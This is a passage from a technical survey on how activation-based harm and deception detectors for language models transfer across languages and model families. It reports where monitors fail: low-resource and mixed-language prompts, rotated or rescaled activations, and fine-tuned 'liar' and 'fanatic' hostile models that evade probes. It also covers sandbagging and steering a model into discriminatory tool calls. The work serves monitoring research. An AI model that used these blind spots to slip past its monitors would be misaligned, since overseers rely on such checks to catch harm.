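In a related test on the same set, the classifiers missed only about 5% of harmful prompts. Unless the calibration of Llama's classifier differed greatly between the two tests, its balanced accuracy of 0.71 implies that it flagged roughly half of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were still machine-translated general instructions, so a classifier could have gained some accuracy by telling native writing from translation.

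### The same test with hard negatives

The harmless requests in the main experiment came from Alpaca and looked nothing like the harmful ones. Balani and Panda argue that this makes the harm signal seem more robust than it is. They trained linear probes on English prompts and applied them unchanged to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard test, both came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound harmful. These are the AUROCs for two models:

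| Language | Tier | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
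| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probes do badly on the hard test, and their scores on the easy test give almost no indication of how badly. For Amharic in Qwen, the 95% interval runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may be no better than guessing.

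AUROC also makes some of the smaller losses look milder than they are. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe on Qwen that flags 1% of these difficult harmless prompts would catch an estimated 87% of harmful prompts in French, 41% in Hindi (where AUROC is 0.93), 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic. Ordinary traffic contains fewer alarming-sounding requests, so an operator could use a lower threshold and catch more.

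These results weaken Aziz and colleagues' broader claim that low-resource failures are not failures of representation. Their narrower claim, that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures, is still plausible because the Swahili result of 0.786 is far above chance. For similar-sounding requests, though, Swahili and Amharic look more like language B than language A, and a new threshold would not be enough.

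### Translation quality and tokenisation

Poor translations could also lower the scores. A small model, NLLB-200-distilled-600M, translated all the prompts. Balani and Panda checked the XSTest translations by using the same model to translate them back into English and comparing the results with the originals. They used chrF, which scores the overlap in short character strings between two texts from 0 to 100.

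Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal chrF scores of about 68. In Qwen, AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese between the easy and hard tests. Translation quality, as measured by chrF, can't explain why it fell so much more for Telugu.

They also calculated a partial correlation, which asks how closely resource tier (T) and the drop in AUROC (D) are related after one allows for chrF (C):

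r(T, D | C) = (r_TD − r_TC × r_CD) / √((1 − r_TC²)(1 − r_CD²))

When languages with fewer resources are given higher tier numbers, the published figures for Qwen give correlations of about 0.81 between tier and drop, −0.58 between tier and chrF, and −0.75 between chrF and drop. The partial correlation between tier and drop, controlling for chrF, is therefore about 0.70 for Qwen, and it is 0.71 for Aya. The published p-values of 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya are those for an ordinary correlation across nine languages. Accounting for the control variable raises them to about 0.06 and 0.05, so the evidence is borderline.

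Tokenisation could also matter, because splitting words into many tokens might weaken the signal that reaches the last token, where the probe reads it. Fertility is the average number of tokens that a model's tokeniser produces per word of the English original. In Qwen, it is 1.07 for Mandarin and 8.19 for Telugu.

Languages with higher fertility tended to lose more. When Balani and Panda controlled for fertility as well as chrF, the partial correlation for tier fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, neither statistically significant. Fertility was not significant either when they controlled for tier and chrF. Fertility can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen, Hindi has slightly more tokens per word than Amharic but a far smaller drop. With nine languages and two control variables, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so the study could have separated these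 explanations only if one of them had a very strong effect.

### What else changed between the tests

The two tests use different harmful prompts as well as different harmless ones, so some of the drop may come from XSTest's harmful prompts being harder to recognise. (The paper once calls these prompts safe requests, which must be a slip, since it labels them harmful.) Keeping the AdvBench prompts and replacing only the harmless ones would isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

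The probes for the two tests also used different layers, because Balani and Panda chose whichever layer worked best in English. In Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Late layers often depend more on the output language. In Aya, however, the hard test used layer 20 of 32, closer to the middle, and the losses were nearly as large, so the choice of layer is probably not the main cause.

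Many of XSTest's harmless prompts rely on English words with two meanings, which can lead to translation errors that chrF would not detect. A weak translator might render "kill a computer process" in Amharic with a verb that applies only to living things. Translating this back would restore "kill" and give a high chrF score, even though the Amharic request had become strange or violent. Such errors would affect the hard test far more than the easy one, and they are more likely in languages the translator handles poorly.

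What a probe detects also depends on which token it reads. Balani and Panda wanted to detect harmfulness rather than refusal, but they used the activation at the end of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly encode the refusal decision. A probe trained there on English may learn to predict refusal, and models refuse much less often in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues also used the final token, so neither their study nor Balani and Panda's shows how well harmfulness detection transfers across languages when the probe reads the end of the user's own text.

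### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

Human translators can avoid some of these problems. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote each question to fit local culture and ways of speaking while keeping its intent.

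The study compares directions inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, the researchers computed the difference of means between harmful and safe prompts. They call the English result, r_en, the refusal direction, although Aziz and colleagues call the same kind of vector a harmfulness direction. For another language's difference vector, r_ℓ, they calculated how much of the English direction remains:

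retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

The percentage retained is the gap between the mean harmful and harmless scores in the other language, divided by the same gap in English. In the invented example, the English means are 6.4 and 1.4, a gap of 5.0. Language A has a gap of 2.7 and so retains 54%, while language B has a gap of 0.4 and retains 8%. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average.

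The table gives the percentages at layer 16, first for literal and then for localised prompts:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1, 1.9 | −7.4, −7.6 | −1.2, 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6, −2.9 | −1.6, −3.7 | 1.0, −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4, −7.7 | 27.3, 27.7 | −1.1, −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7, 2.4 | 5.8, 4.9 | 8.6, 6.6 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10%, and many are negative. These results look much worse than Aziz and colleagues' results, although both studies include Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to compute their direction and chose a layer for each model, while Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported the same layer for all models. The prompts also differed. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

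The retained component also doesn't measure detection accuracy, because it ignores how much scores vary within each group. Even a small gap can separate two groups if their scores barely vary. Oppong and colleagues' English-trained linear probes gave fairly high harm probabilities to harmful Swahili prompts in Mistral, even though the retained component there was negative. We can't tell whether those probes were useful without a false positive rate.

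Localising the prompts changed the retained component by at most about 3 percentage points. In a separate test, the average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. Language seems to have mattered much more than cultural setting, though expressions that disguise harm more thoroughly might be harder to detect.

The difference vectors for literal and localised prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues infer that models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. However, they subtracted activations for the same safe prompts from both sets. If those prompts differ from the harmful ones in topic or style, the two vectors will be similar even if the model does not encode the harmful concepts.

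### Mixing languages in one prompt

Multilingual people often mix languages in a single message, which is called code-switching. Li and colleagues tested harmful-request probes on prompts that mixed English with Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Tamil, Tagalog, Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba or Georgian, and on English prompts. They ran 100 prompts per language through each of four models.

English-trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.503, about the same as guessing. New probes trained on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each of the ten languages averaged 0.497. They did better than the English-trained probes in 19 of the 40 combinations of model and language and worse in 21. A second training run gave a similar average change, but for three of the four models the change was in the opposite direction from the first run. Results were no better for Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model.

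The probes failed on the English prompts as well as the code-switched ones, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.58 on the English prompts. Similar probes identified harmful English requests almost perfectly in Li and colleagues' main experiment, so something other than language probably went wrong. One possible cause is the labels, which came from the text classifier Llama Guard. If they mostly reflected how the model responded, a probe for harmful requests might well do no better than chance. It remains unclear how well activation detectors handle mixed languages.

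### Testing a monitor in a new language

An English-trained detector is a reasonable starting point for high-resource languages, though it may lose some accuracy. In medium-resource languages such as Hindi, it may rank requests well but still miss many harmful ones at a strict threshold. In low-resource languages, an operator should not rely on it without a local test, even if its AUROC on translated AdvBench and Alpaca prompts is close to 1. None of these studies tested named factors such as GAVEL's elements in a low-resource language.

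The operator can first run the detector on ordinary messages that people wrote in the new language. If violations are rare, the share flagged at the English threshold is a good estimate of the false positive rate, and getting it requires no harmful examples. If the threshold flags too many messages, the operator can move it to the score that only 1% of them exceed. This takes several hundred messages, many more than the one or two examples that helped Aziz and colleagues.

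Native speakers should also write matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For a rule such as "threaten AND taxation", they need pairs for each element and for the whole scam, since one badly transferred element breaks the rule. The operator can then translate the pairs into English and run the detector on both versions, with the layer, token position and threshold unchanged. If AUROC is similar but the detector misses more harmful requests in the new language, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC is much lower in the new language, the detector probably needs training on pairs in that language. Poor results in both versions would suggest that the detector performs poorly on this kind of request in any language.

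Test prompts should include the mixed languages and informal spellings that users write, along with matched English prompts to avoid the uncertainty in Li and colleagues' experiment.

Languages where the model is fluent but the detector is weak deserve the most attention. Native speakers in Oppong and colleagues' study found that Mistral could give a coherent harmful answer in Swahili, while Amharic answers from several models often broke down into repetition or corrupted script. A request that the detector misses is more dangerous in the Swahili case, because the user gets a usable answer.

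## Moving detectors between model families

An operator who replaces the monitored model has to check the detector again, even if the users and their languages stay the same. How much work this takes depends on what one hopes to carry over:

| Carried over | Examples | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Texts and rules | Excitation texts, matched pairs, "threaten AND taxation" | Record the new model's activations, train a new detector and set its thresholds |
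| A kind of factor | The expectation that the new model also has a harm direction or a feature for threats | Find the factor in the new model and test it |
| The trained detector | Its weights and thresholds | Fit a map between the two models' activations |

Papers use "cross-model transfer" for all of these, although moving a trained detector is much harder than reusing texts.

### A rotated copy of the same model

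Suppose model B is a copy of model A that turns every activation by 90°, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and whose later layers allow for the turn. The two models write exactly the same text. The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-dimensional example separates harmful from harmless texts perfectly in A. Applied unchanged to B, it gives these scores:

| Text | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B |
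|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (−4, 4) | 0.8 |
| Harmful | (3, 6) | 6.6 | (−6, 3) | −1.2 |
| Harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (−5, 5) | 1.0 |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 |
| Harmless | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |

AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.44, and the old threshold of 3.9 detects nothing. B still contains all the information, so rotating v by the same 90° to (−0.8, 0.6) restores every score, but this requires knowing the rotation.

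Training starts from random weights, and nothing in training ties a concept such as "threat" to particular entries of an activation. Independently trained models therefore arrange their activations differently. They can also differ in the number of layers, the number of entries per activation and the typical size of the values. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, so a detector built for one would run on the other without an error message, but its scores would be meaningless.

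*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined neurons linked to hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. No neuron mattered in every setting, but a few recurred across models, most notably number 4,146 in layer 16. The paper suggests that the models partly share a core mechanism. But neuron numbers are arbitrary in independently trained models, so a recurring number could also come from shared ancestry or chance.

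### GAVEL's texts in four models

Rozenfeld and colleagues ran the same excitation texts through Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, trained a new detector for each model, and applied the same rules to the same kinds of misuse. They transferred the texts and rules but not the detectors, although they write that cognitive elements "transfer directly across models". They report that this method protected all four models, though smaller or weaker ones sometimes had noisier activations.

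The paper compares the models in a chart of weighted accuracy, which combines missed harm and false alarms in one number. Its main table of false positive rates covers only Mistral-7B. The comparison therefore supports reusing the texts, but it doesn't show whether detectors in other models would match Mistral's low false positive rates.

Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that the rules compensate for noise by acting as an ensemble, in which several detectors correct each other's mistakes. This works better for false alarms than for missed harm. Suppose that on a noisier model, the detectors wrongly find each element in 10% of harmless conversations instead of 5%. If the errors are independent, a rule requiring two elements still fires wrongly in only 1% of harmless conversations, up from 0.25%. But if the detectors also miss each element in 10% of scams instead of 5%, the rule catches 81%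 of scams, down from 90%.

Although the texts are shared, the detectors' training data also differ, because each detector trains on revisions written by its own model. A model with strict safety training might refuse to revise hate speech, and its detector would then learn refusals under the label "spread hate speech". An operator should read a sample of the revisions before training on them.

Repeating the procedure takes little computing time. If each of the 6,900 revisions were 50 tokens long, Mistral-7B would need about three hours to write them all on one graphics card, at the speed Rozenfeld and colleagues measured. Choosing layers and checking the new detector probably take more effort.

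### Repeating a probe recipe

For plain probes, the equivalent is to train a new probe on the same labelled data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural networks on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B and reported F1 scores of 99% on the plain prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. They used no other model and list this as a limitation. *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?* (2026), by Khatri and Dun Li Chan, is a reproducibility study of safety probes across model families.

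*AASE* reports results for one recipe in seven models from three families. Its probe for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) had an AUROC of at least 0.88 in every model and 1.00 in Gemma-2-9B. The recipe works in all seven models, but the gap between 0.88 and 1.00 is large in practice. If the scores for attacks and for harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.88 catches only about 25% of attacks when it flags 1% of harmless inputs.

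Thresholds seem to carry over to other models less well than the methods for building detectors. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that measures how far apart harmful and benign content lie in a model's activations to detect whether someone has altered its safety training. The tool's developers tested it on 14 versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, each time setting thresholds on 13 and applying them to the one left out. The tool was correct for 10 of the 14. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

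The same work found that some changes to safety training collapse or rotate the separation between harmful and benign content, while others leave it intact. A detector may therefore fail after fine-tuning, even though the model keeps its name and architecture.

The best layer can change too. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reads its probes about two thirds of the way through each of three models, which is a sensible place to start. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) shows how much can depend on the exact range. The study fine-tuned models to be hostile in certain situations, with a "liar" version that hides its intent and a "fanatic" version that is openly committed to it. After testing probes on Mistral 7B, it repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B, with these detection rates (in percent) for the probe of hostile intent:

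| Gemma layers | "Liar" | "Fanatic" | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17–24 | 100 | 0 | 38 |
| 25–33 | 78 | 64 | 100 |

The layer two thirds of the way through Gemma's 34 layers is in the middle range, where the probe caught one hostile version of the model, the liar, but missed the other, the fanatic. Probes therefore missed the fanatic in both model families. A monitor using Gemma's late layers would have been useless, because the probe there flagged the unmodified model more than either hostile version.

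An operator also has to repeat the tests in other languages, because the overlap between harm and language features was much smaller in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. The operator has to repeat causal checks too, because intervention methods agreed more closely in some families than in others.

### Activations a hundred times larger

A method for training probes on one model family can fail on another for a purely numerical reason. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, trained probes to detect hallucinations in their 8-billion-parameter model, following a method that had worked on Llama-3.1-8B. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the probes failed at first because the length of the activation vectors grows roughly a hundredfold towards the deeper layers.

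A probe can fail when activations are on a different scale, as the earlier logistic regression example shows. With weights (1.2, 1.6) and an offset of −7.8, a harmless text at (1, 2) gets a probability of σ(−3.4) = 0.03. If the same text had the activation (100, 200), the probability would be σ(432.2), or practically 1, and almost any other text at that scale would get nearly the same probability. A newly trained probe can compensate by learning smaller weights, but training settings that suit ordinary activations may not make the weights small enough.

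Part of the solution was layer normalisation, which rescales each activation:

h′ = (h − m) / s

Here m is the mean of the activation's entries and s is their standard deviation. The activations (2, 4, 6) and (200, 400, 600) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so their difference in size no longer affects the probe.

The developers also had to fix the numerical precision, because rounding can erase small differences between large values. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers from 1,024 to 2,048 are spaced 8 apart, so adding 3 to 1,104 still gives 1,104. With both changes, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90. It was detecting hallucination, but a harm probe reading those layers could run into the same problem. A poor first result in a new family is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

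### A small model that predicts a larger one's mistakes

Gallifant and colleagues report "cross-model transfer" from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B-IT, the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model. They had 9B-IT answer factual questions and used GPT-4o mini to label each answer correct or incorrect. They then ran the questions through the 2B model and trained a logistic regression on its SAE features to predict whether 9B-IT had answered correctly, so they did not move a detector from one model to the other.

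Macro F1 was above 80% when the questions came with the right supporting passage. It dropped by about 20% when the researchers removed the passage or swapped its contents. Features from the 2B model worked nearly as well as 9B-IT's own, and sometimes better.

The small model's activations help to predict the larger model's mistakes, but this may be because the same questions are hard for both models. Any capable reader could also judge from the text alone whether a passage supports an answer. Comparison with a text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much the activations add. The experiment concerned factual accuracy, so it gives no direct evidence about harm.

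An operator who can't read a commercial model's activations might still be able to detect harm by running a small open model on the same text and monitoring that one, much as Rakuten does to find personal information. The operator can then keep the same detector when the main model changes. But the detector can't read the main model's own decision to comply or refuse, and Mishra and colleagues found that the best results in their comparison relied on that decision.

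### Reusing a dictionary in a related model

In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues did move a trained component, applying SAEs trained on the text model Gemma 2 to PaliGemma 2, a related model that also accepts images. The features were useful for classifying pictures. In a similar test, they applied SAEs from the first-generation Gemma 2B model to a Gemma-based version of LLaVA, another model that accepts images, and looked at which features fired on 100 pictures of each kind of object.

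At the first layer, the feature that fired most often on dolphin pictures had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment. By layer 10, a feature labelled as underwater animals and marine research fired on 88 of the 100 dolphin pictures. At layer 12, a feature for buildings fired on 87 of the skyscraper pictures. Since the researchers did not retrain the SAE, at least some directions must have kept their meaning when the text model became an image model.

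The cloud pictures show that the labels need checking again. Of the two most frequent features at layer 12, one had a label about divine creation and the other had a label about cloud computing. Each fired on around 90 of the pictures. The cloud computing feature probably responds to clouds or the word "cloud" more broadly than its label suggests. A "threat" feature could change in a similar way when a developer adapts a chat model to a new kind of input.

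This kind of reuse depends on shared ancestry. Gemma's SAE features have no counterpart with the same number in Llama.

### Learned maps between activation spaces

If two models' activations are related in a regular way, researchers can estimate the relation from examples. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) do this for interventions that affect whether a model makes harmful tool calls, such as changing a system setting or rejecting a job applicant. They build on work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) and by Bello and colleagues (2025), who used learned maps to transfer safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones.

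Bonás and colleagues give the same harmless prompts to a small source model and a larger receiver and record both activations at the last token of each prompt. They then look for a matrix W and an offset b such that

h_receiver ≈ W h_source + b

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per activation and Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192, so a full matrix between them would contain about 34 million numbers, too many to estimate reliably from a modest set of prompts. The researchers therefore first centre each model's activations and reduce them to the 256 axes along which they vary most. They then use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, to predict the receiver's 256 values from the source's. This requires only 65,536 coefficients. Finally, they convert the prediction back into a full activation.

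Once W is known, the source direction d becomes

d_receiver = W d / ‖W d‖

The offset cancels because a direction is the difference between two points, and the offset shifts both equally. For the rotated model B, W would be the 90° rotation, so the formula would give (−0.8, 0.6).

The three model pairs were Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, Ministral-3-8B and 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B and 70B. In one example, a user asks for a filter that excludes job applicants who went to public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B normally refused and explained that this would be discriminatory. It proposed the filter after the researchers mapped a direction associated with harmful calls from the 8B model and added it to the 14B model. A direction computed in the 14B model itself had the same effect. Bonás and colleagues report successful transfer to models of up to 70 billion parameters.

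The method still needs data from the receiver. The researchers fitted the map without harmful prompts, but they chose the layer and strength of the intervention separately for each receiver. The chosen layers were at different relative depths, such as layer 26 of 32 in the small Llama model and layer 78 of 80 in the large one. The choice of layer for Qwen3.5-9B is uncertain because only two responses in its validation set were harmful, and both came from one group of related requests.

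A map is most useful when the receiver rarely misbehaves, since there may then be too few harmful responses to estimate a direction directly. But if the harmless prompts used to fit the map hardly vary along the direction for "threat", they provide little information about where to map that direction, and the reduction to 256 axes may discard it altogether.

### Moving a detector through a map

Mapping a direction from one model to another takes a different calculation for a detector than for an intervention. Suppose model C stretches the first entry of each activation threefold, so (x, y) becomes (3x, y). The texts at (2, 4) and (3, 2), which scored 4.4 and 3.4 in model A, are now at (6, 4) and (9, 2). Mapping v forward, as one would for an intervention, gives (1.8, 0.8) before rescaling. The texts now score 14.0 and 17.8, so the second wrongly ranks above the first.

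To move a detector, one needs a map in the opposite direction, from the new model's activations back to the old model's. If h_A ≈ M h_C + c, then

v · h_A ≈ (Mᵀ v) · h_C + v · c

In the example, Mᵀ v is (0.2, 0.8), which restores the scores of 4.4 and 3.4. For a pure rotation, both calculations give the same direction. Without the offset v · c, the old threshold would be wrong. Bonás and colleagues' success with interventions is therefore encouraging for detectors but doesn't test them. Each of their pairs also comes from a single family, so their results don't show whether a map from Llama to Qwen would preserve a harm score.

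Model families also often split text into different tokens, so an activation for part of a word in one model may have no exact counterpart in another. Reading only the last token of a prompt, as Bonás and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but a system such as GAVEL needs a score for every token.

### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train one sparse autoencoder on several models together. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share a single list of features. One version of the training feeds in model A's activation for a text and requires the features to rebuild the activations of both A and B:

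z = ReLU(E_A h_A + b_A)

ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A

ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B

Training then repeats this with B's activation as the input. If the training works, feature 512 has the same meaning in both models, although its direction is different in each. People would have to name the feature only once, and a rule could refer to it in either model.

Even with the shared list, a feature for threats could split into several or fail to appear, as in other SAEs. Training also favours features that help rebuild both models' activations, so it may miss a concept that only one model represents clearly. The decisive test for harm detection would be to choose features and thresholds using texts run through model A, then measure true and false positives in model B without adjusting either.

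### Little public evidence from the largest models

Most published experiments still use small models. *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), for example, tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Exceptions include Karne's probe for Gemma-4-31B and the two studies that used Llama-3.1-70B, Bonás and colleagues' on interventions and Li and colleagues' on mixed-language prompts.

The safety organisation Apollo Research also trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a post on LessWrong, tried similar probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on role-playing had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, so in all five models they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. The author does not take this as evidence against Apollo's result, since a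 larger model might behave differently. Testing the 70-billion-parameter model on the same pair of datasets would help separate the effect of model size from that of the data.

The evidence for the leading commercial models comes from the companies that make them. Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI have described probes for Gemini, Claude and Beam, but outsiders can't repeat the tests because they can't read these models' activations. The companies could still publish a probe's error rates on a fixed test set before and after a model update, both with the probe's old weights and after retraining it. This would show how long a detector keeps working without requiring them to release the model.
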